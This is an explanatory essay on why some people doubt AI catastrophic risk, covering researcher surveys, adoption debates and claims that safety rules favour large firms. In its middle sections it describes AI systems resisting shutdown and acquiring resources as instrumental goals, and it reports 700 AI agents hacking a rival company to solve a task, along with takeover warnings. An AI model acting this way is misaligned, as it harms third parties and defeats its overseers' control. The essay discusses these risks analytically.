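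Field included a small experiment that could separate these explanations. Each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings: an excerpt from Stuart Russell about AI systems with the wrong objectives, Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a dramatic near future. The fourth, for comparison, was a Wired article on preventing misuse of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Their ratings moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

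If sceptics had never met the arguments, a clear statement of them might change some minds. The experiment was too small to rule out such an effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, and the reading took less than five minutes. But some respondents had clearly understood the argument and rejected it. One complained that the text extrapolated "naively from a graph", and said anyone able to predict the future from trends would be rich from the stock market.

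Field also asked what people most often get wrong about catastrophic risk. One respondent said the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all", another that language models have no motivations of their own, and a third that the real problem is "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Better-known researchers have made each of these objections in more detail.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a sceptical review of two popular doom scenarios, describes the classic argument for catastrophe as a chain of three steps: AI starts to improve itself ever faster (an "intelligence explosion"), this produces superintelligence, and the superintelligence has goals that are lethal to us. Anyone who doubts every step will give the whole chain a low probability. If each step has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chain has a 12.5% chance. At 20% each, it has a 0.8%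 chance. This calculation leaves out disasters that don't require an intelligence explosion, such as a terrorist attack with an engineered virus.

### The argument that current methods will not get there

Many AI researchers have doubted that the methods behind today's systems can produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). The best-known evidence comes from a report on the future of the field by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), which assembled a panel of 24 experienced researchers and surveyed the wider community. Of the 475 respondents, about two-thirds worked mainly in academia and a fifth were students. According to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that adding more computing power and data to current models would lead to AGI.

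The 76% may not describe all 475 respondents, because it probably comes from those interested in AGI. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body.

One reason for the panel's doubts was that AI systems in early 2025 struggled with long-term planning, couldn't learn continuously and had no structured memory of past episodes, according to The Decoder's summary, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Many respondents also thought the field needed a different kind of technique. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% estimated that at least half of the methods for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they manipulate explicit facts and rules instead of relying only on patterns learned from data. Kinas (2026),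 in *Insights from the Frontier*, lists similar gaps from January 2026 interviews with LeCun, Amodei, Demis Hassabis and others: continual learning, long-term planning and "world models", which are internal representations of how the world works.

Progress since then has weakened this argument. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared earlier forecasts with what happened over 18 months. The AI researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI solved one in September 2026. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of them. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, AI reached 94% by September 2026, while Todd, who was more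 bullish than most forecasters, had predicted 32% by the end of the year. Forecasters also generally expected that by the end of 2026 AI would manage, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. AI reached that level in April.

Todd isn't a neutral judge, having argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But the comparison includes Todd's own mistakes, and in most of them Todd also underestimated progress.

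Sceptics reply that mathematics is unusual because a proof is either right or wrong, so developers can train a system on an enormous number of problems and reward it for correct answers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks like this and on open-ended ones, where success is harder to check. In one of their evaluations, frontier agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

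The AAAI respondents could also turn out to be right only in a narrow sense. Todd attributes recent progress to training on more data, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), giving models more time to reason, and software that lets them act as agents. A respondent who took "scaling up" to mean only training on more data could say that developers had to add something else, as predicted. But the 76% would then offer little reassurance, since the systems became much more capable anyway.

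Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* cites the AAAI figure in questioning whether AGI is near. But if current methods fail to produce AGI, researchers will look for better ones, with more money and computing power than they have ever had. The objection is therefore a reason to expect the danger later, and a reason to think it small only if better methods are a very long way off.

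The AAAI respondents still seem to have seen some reason for concern. TechSpot reports that 77% put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. According to The Decoder, 82% wanted public control of AGI, though 70% opposed a pause in research. Field's survey also found both doubt about the more dramatic claims and support for precautions.

### The argument that machines need not want power

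Yann LeCun, who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe close to zero, has long argued that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. He says humans compete for power because they evolved as social animals for whom status mattered, and engineers have no reason to build the same urges into AI systems. On this view, people who fear a takeover are projecting a human failing onto machines. More than a third of Field's respondents similarly agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals.

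The standard reply is that machines could be dangerous without any such urge. It's difficult to state exactly what we want, which the AAAI report calls the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Suppose a very capable system has a goal that differs slightly from what its designers meant. It can't achieve the goal if someone shuts it down, and it can achieve more of it with more money and computing power. It therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown and acquire resources, whatever the goal is. This is the instrumental convergence that most of Field's respondents didn't know about.

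The AAAI report overstates the case when it calls such intermediate goals "logical necessities" for almost any objective. If a system completes a short task and stops, what happens to it afterwards has little bearing on its objective. So LeCun may be right that people *could* build powerful machines that don't seek power. It is less clear that they know how to do so reliably, and the AAAI report calls today's methods for making systems do what we want "extremely brittle".

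The Los Angeles Times reported that 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, working together on a problem in the summer of 2026, hacked a rival company in order to solve it. It also described a sharp rise in loss-of-control incidents that year, and research in which AI systems tended to seek power, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The hack is a good example of what the reply to LeCun predicts, because the agents did something harmful as a means to an ordinary end, without needing to be given a desire for conquest.

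It is much weaker evidence of a coming takeover. OpenAI responded by promising to strengthen its monitoring, and it temporarily paused the training of a powerful model. Optimists told the newspaper that people usually notice problems and fix them, as they did with the Y2K bug, and that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and operate things in the physical world. This is reassuring about systems that people can still catch, but the worry is about later systems that are better at avoiding detection, and successful fixes to weaker systems don't show whether people could catch those.

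Someone could also accept LeCun's point entirely and still see a risk. David Krueger, who runs a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, told the Los Angeles Times that people increasingly delegate decisions to AI, including whom to kill in war. If companies and armies keep handing over control because it is cheaper or faster, machines could gain a great deal of power even if they have no desire for it.

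### The argument that institutions adapt and adoption is slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will change the world, but expect this to take decades. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method and getting people to use it. They found that organisations still relied on simple statistical models, decades behind the research, in a range of high-stakes uses, and that safety was a major reason. Epic, a medical software company, developed a tool to predict sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Hospitals that have experienced this will be careful with the next tool, which gives people time to find its faults before many lives depend on it.

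Evidence of slow adoption is easy to find. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted by the journalist Derek Thompson, says that AI cannot yet do any job from 2022 end to end, "not even translator or customer support associate". Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* (2026) notes that AI may be solving famous problems in mathematics, but its writer's bank still can't produce a chatbot that resolves a problem with a funds transfer. Todd, who thinks nearly everyone underestimated AI's capabilities, agrees that it has not yet had large effects on economic growth or employment.

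The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid takeoff, answered the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The biggest problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that a hospital's caution about adopting AI offers no protection from a danger that begins inside an AI company. Developers can use a new model as soon as they finish training it, and one of its main uses is building the next one. The 700 agents that hacked OpenAI's rival didn't need a customer to approve a purchase first, and criminals don't wait for regulators' approval.

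Narayanan accepts part of this. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own progress by automating AI research. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but is "not particularly losing sleep over it", and argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

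In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation, STABL, to study the question. They now expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore don't want to rely on making each model safe or on keeping models out of the wrong hands. They want society to become more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm, and they consider resilience the most neglected defence. They criticise AI chief executives for assuming that superintelligence would overcome every practical obstacle, and point out that some of the industry's fiercest critics assume the same.

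This group considers AI important. "We're not AI skeptics," Narayanan told the conference, comparing AI's importance to that of the industrial revolution. They doubt that its effects will come quickly and that it is useful to put all one's effort into slowing the technology down. Much of their disagreement with the AI Futures Project is about whether AI can soon do open-ended research without human help. Researchers can test this, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations each time the models improve.

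### The argument that the warnings distract from present harms

The linguist Emily Bender argues that warnings of extinction leave out the harm AI companies are already doing. In *"AI safety" is AI hype* (2024), she criticised an article in Time about a report that the US government had commissioned. The report recommended a legal limit on the computing power used to train AI models, and urgent consideration of a ban on publishing the weights of powerful ones, possibly with jail for violators. Bender objected that the report located the danger in the weights and ignored how companies were taking creative work, exploiting the workers who clean up AI output, polluting the information that people rely on, and harming the environment with energy-hungry models. She added that organisations use algorithms to avoid responsibility for their decisions. In her view, "doomers" and "boosters" are having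 a private conversation about how powerful the technology is, which excludes the people harmed by it.

The strength of Bender's list of harms is that it doesn't depend on any forecast. But the conclusion that catastrophe deserves less attention assumes that catastrophe is unlikely, since concern about human extinction would hardly be a distraction if there were a serious chance of it. Bender therefore also argues that the danger is imaginary, but this part of her case is weaker. She describes fear of losing control as a belief that "piles of linear algebra" will "combust into consciousness". The usual argument about misaligned goals requires only that a machine pursue its goal effectively, whether or not it is conscious. Bender also thought it took an imaginative leap to believe that AI would help someone make weapons much more than a web search or a library would. Two years later, the Los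 Angeles Times reported that AI had helped scientists design new viruses.

The AAAI panel's chapter on ethics and safety calls the division between present and future harms "misleading", because AI can already be unsafe and building AI with a significant chance of wiping out humanity would also be wrong. People concerned with present harms and people concerned with future ones have long campaigned together against autonomous weapons. Most of the AAAI respondents (56%) wanted the two communities to coordinate better, although the ethical problem they chose most often was misinformation (75%). Causes compete for money and attention, but in one large experiment, reading about existential risk did not make people less concerned about immediate harms.

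### Who has changed their mind

Since early 2025, the people who have most visibly changed their minds are those who had expected AI to progress more slowly. The economist Dani Rodrik used to believe that judgement and imagination would remain human work, and admits in Social Europe's *The Five Stages of AI Grief* (2026) that he clung to this view for comfort. He gave it up after a chatbot repeatedly produced useful ideas unprompted.

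Several people who follow AI closely revised their forecasts in November 2026, after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on the pace of progress. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, discusses three of them. The AI Futures Project now thinks AI that can fully automate AI research will more likely than not arrive in 2027. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also moved to an earlier date. Paul Christiano, a veteran safety researcher, warned that AI could take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause. thezvi thinks the changes are in the right direction but long overdue, and worries that some people are now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

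These people mainly changed their minds about when superhuman AI might arrive. None of them had called the danger imaginary, and a sceptic such as LeCun could accept a much earlier date without expecting the AI to turn on us. Meta's tone has nevertheless changed since LeCun was its chief AI scientist. Its current AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned in November 2026 that people could lose control of self-improving AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

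Some people who warn about AI have also admitted to exaggerating its social effects, though not the risk of extinction. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. In a June 2026 interview, which Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026) quotes, he gave two reasons why the prediction was wrong. Cheaper readings led hospitals to order more scans, which kept radiologists busy. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked people and only interpreted scans. Townhall, a conservative outlet, takes the mistake as a reason not to regulate AI. Hinton hasn't drawn that conclusion, and recently said that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act.

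Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, has made a similar concession about his 2021 forecast of what AI would look like by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, on their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo accepted the second point in a discussion with one of them. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a reason to prepare for surprises instead of relying on forecasts. It is also a reason to be careful with confident claims about extinction, or that people and governments will respond in time to prevent it, because both depend on predictions about society as well as about AI's capabilities.

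## Surveys that ask researchers what worries them most

A researcher who rarely thinks about human extinction can still give a probability for it on a questionnaire, so an open question gives a better idea of what researchers have on their minds. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked thousands of them "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only about 3% named existential risk. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) contrast this with the prominence of existential risk in the media and in policy. The result is compatible with the median probability of 10% that AI Impacts found about five months later, though the two seem to clash.

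### How the UCL survey worked

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers to estimate the probability of extinction. They say this treats researchers as forecasters, reveals little about how uncertain they are and leaves no room for other ideas of what the risks might be. Their own survey therefore combined agree-or-disagree questions and lists of possible harms with a blank box where people could write anything.

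Nobody keeps a list of the world's AI researchers, so the team made one from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before journal review. They collected 43,325 papers from January 2020 to February 2024 in four categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. The papers had 165,226 authors, and the team emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. They sent two reminders and offered no payment.

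This method reaches a wider group than AI Impacts does, which invites people who have published at leading conferences. The group includes scientists in other fields who use AI as a tool, and social scientists who study it. Three-quarters of respondents said their job mostly involved AI, 71% had a doctorate and 77% worked in universities or research organisations. They worked in 92 countries, but the questionnaire was only in English, and just 8% of those who named a country worked in China.

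People quote different response rates for this survey because they count different things. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 (7.6%) started the questionnaire and 5,318 (5.3%) finished it. The team analysed 4,260 responses (4.3%), all from people who finished and had ticked a consent box. O'Donovan and colleagues report a 7.6% response rate, while critics put it at about 4%. The lower figure is more useful for judging bias, because people who didn't finish had no influence on the results.

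On either count, the response rate is lower than the 15% that AI Impacts got in 2023, when it paid people $50. Anyone who dismisses the AI Impacts results because most researchers didn't reply should therefore be at least as doubtful about these results. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. If those people cared especially about AI's effects on society, worries such as misinformation and unemployment would look more common than they are.

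### What the researchers wrote

Of the 4,260 respondents, 3,718 wrote something in the box. The team tried sorting the answers with software, found it unhelpful and read them instead. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into 65 categories, which the team discussed and reduced to 51 before sorting the rest. Each answer could go into up to three categories.

| Main worry | Share of answers | What the category covers |
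|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing human workers |
| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under human control |
| Power concentration | 3.9% | Control of AI by a few dominant actors |
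| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Nothing | 1.4% | An explicit statement that AI is no cause for concern |

The most common worry accounts for only about a tenth of the answers. Existential risk ranks sixteenth, behind bias, privacy and the difficulty of explaining what goes on inside AI models.

That position depends heavily on how finely the team divided the categories. Three others are closely related to existential risk: alignment and control (4.0%), "advanced AI", meaning superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), and disempowerment, the loss of human agency or meaning through automation (1.0%). Together with existential risk, they would make up 10.4% of answers if no answer fell into more than one of the four categories, almost level with malicious use. If the categories overlapped as much as possible, the total would be only 4.0%.

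The true share of answers that mentioned at least one of the four categories related to existential risk is probably closer to 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. The separate shares for those four add up to 26.8%, so only a few answers can have mentioned more than one. If the four existential risk categories overlap similarly little, their combined share would be between 9% and 10%.

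But some of those answers have little to do with catastrophe. The example for "advanced AI" is "I think the most interesting one is AGI", which barely expresses a worry. The example for alignment is about using AI for important decisions without knowing whether it serves our interests, which could apply to a bank's lending software. The safest estimate is that between 3% and 10% of respondents were most worried about advanced AI escaping human control or causing a catastrophe.

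Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, makes a similar concession in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Karanam answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not", but adds that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI.

Some answers about malicious use could also reflect fears of catastrophe. Someone who expects terrorists to use AI to design a virus that could kill most of humanity would belong in that category. We can't tell how many people had something like this in mind because, according to Karanam, few of those who mentioned misuse described a particular case. At least one respondent clearly didn't, and was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI" but about people using much stupider AI for their own benefit.

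The coding also required judgement. One respondent called AI a powerful tool that can be "misused in the wrong hands". O'Donovan and colleagues use this as their example of misuse, but "the wrong hands" suggests malice, and another coder might have put it under malicious use. They don't report how often two people coding the same answers independently would have agreed, so small differences between neighbouring categories mean very little.

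More respondents named hype than existential risk, but this does not directly support the claim that safety concerns are overstated, because the hype category covers exaggerated promises as well as exaggerated fears. The example answer is a complaint about both people who "overhype" AI and people who see it as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie".

Hype was the main worry of 10% of respondents who denied that AGI is inevitable, compared with 2% of those who thought it is. Existential risk and alignment were the main worry of 1% of the first group and 5% of the second. Much of the concern about hype probably comes from people who think the technology itself is oversold.

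### Why 3% and 10% do not conflict

In the UCL survey, 3% of respondents named extinction when they had room for one main worry. That share doesn't measure how likely they thought extinction was. The 10% in the AI Impacts survey is a probability. In December 2024, half of the researchers who answered its basic question put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or higher.

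Asking researchers for their main worry produces small percentages for almost every answer. The UCL questionnaire also let people tick any number of possible harms from a list. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that 77% ticked misinformation and fake news, but only 8.8% of the written answers named misinformation as the main worry. Researchers can take a harm seriously without naming it as their main worry, so the 3% figure for extinction doesn't show that the other 97% think extinction is impossible.

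Maria, a hypothetical researcher in image recognition, expects AI to turn out well on the whole but sees a 10% chance that it will eventually cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, probably late in the century. She is almost certain that fake videos will distort the next election in her country. She could honestly answer "10%" when AI Impacts asks for the probability of such a catastrophe and "fake videos" when UCL asks for her main worry.

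Suppose Maria's worry about a harm is its probability multiplied by how bad it feels to her, on a scale from 0 to 100. Fake videos have a 95% chance of causing a harm that she rates at 20, which gives 19. Extinction has a 10% chance and a rating of 100, which gives 10, so fake videos worry her more. If she instead rated extinction as a thousand times worse than a distorted election, a 10% chance of it would worry her about a hundred times more than the videos. Maria's answers are compatible only because her feelings don't grow in proportion to the size of the disaster, or because she cares less about things that are far off.

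If the two surveys reached people with broadly similar views, there must be many researchers like Maria. In the AI Impacts survey, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%. Even if all of the 3.4% who named existential risk in the UCL survey would also have given one that high, that leaves nearly 48% of researchers who would do so but have a different main worry. With the broader total of 10.4%, the share is about 40%.

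The same combination shows up within single surveys. Far more of AI Impacts' respondents were seriously concerned about false information than about an AI causing a catastrophe. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, most researchers thought self-improving AI could plausibly become a major risk to humanity, but most also saw the major risks in how people might use AI and in its effects on society, according to Playtech. The poll had 103 respondents, so its margin of error would be about ten percentage points even if the sample was random, which it may not have been.

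Experts rank the risks differently again when they estimate how likely each is to cause a catastrophe. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave concentration of power an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 and false information a 12.8% chance, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*. In the UCL answers, misinformation ranked third and power concentration thirteenth.

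These differences limit what we can conclude from the 3% figure about whether AI safety is overhyped. It is reasonable evidence that extinction is less prominent among researchers' worries than in public debate, and people like Sarah Shoker, who think the subject crowds out other dangers, can fairly cite it. But it doesn't show that researchers want less attention paid to extinction, because someone can worry most about another risk and still want precautions against this one.

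The 3% is also not evidence for Andrew Ng's view that the probability of extinction is vanishingly small. AI Impacts' 10% is relevant to that view, though it may be a guess, and it doesn't show how much attention the danger deserves. Field asked researchers more directly whether catastrophic risks are overstated, and 43% of a small sample agreed.

O'Donovan and colleagues go further and say that policymakers and researchers should work on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". A count of people's main worries can't justify this conclusion, because it doesn't measure how likely or serious the future risks are.

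They also conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology in the sense of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change the world gradually. Yet 51% of their respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. The questionnaire didn't define AGI or give a date, so some of the 51% may have had something modest or distant in mind. Even so, it is odd to say researchers see AI as normal when half of them think AGI is inevitable.

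### Researchers are more hopeful than the public, and worry about similar things

Many researchers who worry about AI are also optimistic about it. In the UCL survey, 54% said that AI has more benefits than risks, 33% that the two are roughly equal and 9% that the risks are greater, Tech Brew reports. O'Donovan and colleagues compared these answers with a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, in which 28% of the public thought the risks were greater. Among the public, 36% didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

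The public's and the researchers' fears were much more alike. Both groups chose from the same list of harms, and most often picked disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth most common choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact. The comparison is approximate because the public sample was British and the researchers came from all over the world. However, the British researchers didn't differ much from the others.

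Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* compares experts with the public in the United States. Both groups were highly concerned about AI spreading inaccurate information, but the public worried more than experts about losing jobs to AI. O'Donovan and colleagues report that Pew's 1,013 experts were more optimistic than the public, and that both groups wanted more regulation. So company heads aren't the only people who want rules. But someone who wants rules for medical software or fake videos may not want the kind of safety law that open-source developers fear.

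Bao, Calice and Brossard surveyed 2,352 AI scientists for a 2025 paper, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise. They used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers, and compared the scientists with members of the public. The largest group of scientists, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, a view shared by 21.2% of the public.

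A further 20.6% of the scientists were simply positive, 9.5% were sceptical, 28.8% were what Bao and colleagues call "ambiguous", and 0.2% were indifferent. Among the public, 25.3% were sceptical and only 4.4% were simply positive. The response rate was 8%, so these figures could also be quite inaccurate.

If scientists in general resemble this sample, many of the 54% in the UCL survey who said AI has more benefits than risks may well also think the risks are large. Someone can expect the benefits to be greater without thinking the risks have been exaggerated, so optimism about AI is poor evidence that a person thinks AI safety is overhyped.

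Other answers from the UCL respondents suggest that they take the risks seriously. Four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed. Disagreeing doesn't necessarily mean wanting AI to slow down, since someone content with the current pace might also disagree. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's full report on the survey, reports that researchers thought it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits. This counts against the view that researchers are tired of hearing about risk, although "risks" here includes everything from cybercrime to extinction.

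All these answers date from summer 2024, before wide access to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Some respondents may have since changed their minds about how quickly AI should progress or what worries them most.

### Industry power and open models

The UCL survey is also somewhat relevant to the claim that safety talk protects large firms. O'Donovan and colleagues found that most respondents thought the technology industry has too big a role in setting AI research priorities, and that most wanted advanced AI models to be open source.

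The second result is hard to interpret because the questionnaire didn't define "open source", as O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge. One respondent might have been thinking of Meta's Llama, and another of a model that meets the Open Source Initiative's stricter definition. We also can't tell from the answers whether respondents would make an exception for a model that could help someone build a weapon, and much of the legal argument is about that exception.

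An older survey suggests that many researchers would allow exceptions. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports that in 2019 only 22% of 524 machine-learning researchers thought scientists must share the trained model every time they publish. This doesn't mean that support for openness has grown since then, because a person can want advanced models to be open source as a general rule and still reject a duty to share every model.

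Few researchers named corporate power as their main worry, even though most had misgivings about the industry's role. In the written answers, 3.9% mentioned the concentration of power, 3.2% the pursuit of profit and 2.1% technology companies. Together these make up at most 9.2% of the answers, slightly less than the 10.4% for the four categories related to existential risk. Anyone who cites the 3.4% as proof that researchers don't care about extinction would also have to conclude from the 3.9% that they don't care about concentrated power.

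Researchers at companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype (7% vs. 4%) or jobs (9% vs. 7%) as their main worry. According to Karanam, about the same share of researchers in universities and industry named existential risk.

If the whole industry were stoking fear for commercial reasons, one might expect its researchers to be the least likely to say that the public worries too much. But their answers are weak evidence about the companies accused of using safety talk to entrench themselves. "Industry" here means any firm whose staff post papers online, and most of those researchers have no say in what OpenAI or Anthropic tells a government. Executives could also exaggerate a danger that their own engineers play down.

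Researchers in industry didn't always take their employers' side, either. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AI companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images, and only a quarter of respondents said yes. Among researchers in industry, 43% wanted companies to get explicit permission from the creators first, nearly as many as in universities (47%). Such a rule would be expensive for most AI companies, but it might help the largest ones, which can afford licences that start-ups can't. Researchers who dislike the industry's power could therefore end up supporting a rule that adds to it.

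Something similar could happen with liability. O'Donovan and colleagues found that two-thirds of respondents wanted developers to be responsible for the effects their AI systems have on the world. If at least half of respondents wanted advanced models to be open source, at least a sixth must have held both views. These are difficult to combine in a law, because the developer of an open-weight model can't stop other people from changing it. A developer held strictly responsible for whatever the model later does might decide not to release it.

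The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts on the future of AI and found them polarised over how concentrated the industry will remain, with few in between. The Council suggests that one camp expects better models to keep requiring more data and computing power, so that only a few organisations can afford to build them. The other expects technical breakthroughs to make frontier models smaller and cheaper. Most of the experts (68%) thought the productivity gains from AI would go mainly to advanced economies or a small number of private actors. If the first camp is right, a few companies could dominate AI even without safety laws.

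None of these results shows whether researchers accept the entrenchment claim. The UCL question was about who sets research priorities, and none of the nine statements in Field's survey was about whether warnings of catastrophe help large companies against smaller rivals. A researcher could think companies have far too much influence over the field and still believe their executives are sincerely afraid of what they are building.

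## How safety rules could favour large firms over open-source developers

By the 1980s, economists had explained how a company can profit from a rule that costs it money, and why sincere campaigners often end up on that company's side. People who claim that AI safety rules would entrench large firms rely on these ideas, sometimes by name. They rarely discuss details such as who is exempt, though by the same reasoning the effect depends on them.

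### Who makes the claim

In June 2023, a week after the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that chief executives of AI companies would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-up and open-source competition.

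Andrew Ng made a similar accusation that October and has repeated it since. In *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), he wrote that companies training large models had pushed governments to burden their competitors, including open-source ones, and that a few entrepreneurs had used the supposed danger to interest investors. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (March 2026), he compared AI with nuclear power. He said oil companies had spent years making people afraid of nuclear energy, and that millions had died early from air pollution because countries burned other fuels instead.

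In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. A month later, Anthropic published a report on a cyberattack that the company said AI had carried out almost without human help, and a US senator called for tougher rules. Yann LeCun replied that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to get open models regulated out of existence (The Decoder, *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*).

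Sacks returned to the subject in September 2026, after Dario Amodei and Sam Altman called for slower development. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told them to go ahead, since Anthropic and OpenAI had "a duopoly on frontier intelligence" and needed nobody's permission. He added that if they insisted on their preferred rules first, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

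Sacks's argument has a gap. A company that slows down alone may lose its lead, and Amodei wants regulation partly because it would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate. But a cartel also needs to bind outsiders, because its members can't keep prices up if an outsider undercuts them. Wanting a law that binds everyone is therefore consistent with either concern for safety or a wish to limit competition.

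### Three versions of the claim

The harshest version of the claim is that executives are lying when they warn that AI could kill everyone, and that they do it only because fear is useful to them. To test this, we need evidence of what they believe, such as what they wrote before they had anything to sell.

Andreessen mostly makes a milder claim, that the warnings are sincere but companies exploit them. He divides supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists", who believe in the danger, and "Bootleggers", who stand to profit, and says the Bootleggers get their way "even when the Baptists are right". But he also says that anyone with a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a Bootlegger, and links to a Stanford project as one example. The writer Alan Jacobs, in his annotations to the essay, objects that the Stanford researchers had found many benefits in AI as well as some causes for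 concern. Andreessen's test would also apply to Andreessen himself, because his firm invests in AI start-ups that strict rules could hurt.

The claim that safety rules favour large firms does not depend on bad faith. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* accepts that Amodei may have "some benevolent intentions", but argues that only established companies could afford to comply with the rules he proposes. The evidence for this version of the claim is the text of the rules and what they would cost each developer.

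Some critics think AI executives talk about extinction to avoid regulation, as Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. In 2023 the European Union was negotiating its AI Act with documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes in mind, and talk of a future catastrophe made those problems look small. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and seconds later praised voluntary rules that American AI companies had designed. Kayser-Bril and Sacks can't both be right about the main purpose of the warnings, since Sacks thinks Anthropic wants more regulation. A company could still resist rules on present harms while asking for expensive ones on future dangers.

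### Why a company might want regulation

In his classic 1971 article, *The theory of economic regulation*, the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. People now associate the idea of "regulatory capture" with Stigler, though Carrigan and Coglianese note in a chapter about the article that he never used the phrase in it.

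Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: money, control over the entry of new rivals, limits on substitutes, and fixed prices. Subsidies attract new firms that then share the money, a problem that keeping rivals out avoids. When Stigler wrote, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new major airline start since its creation in 1938. Butter producers wanted to suppress margarine, which was a substitute for their product. A free open-weight model is a roughly similar substitute for a large AI firm's product, because it is cheaper and good enough for many customers.

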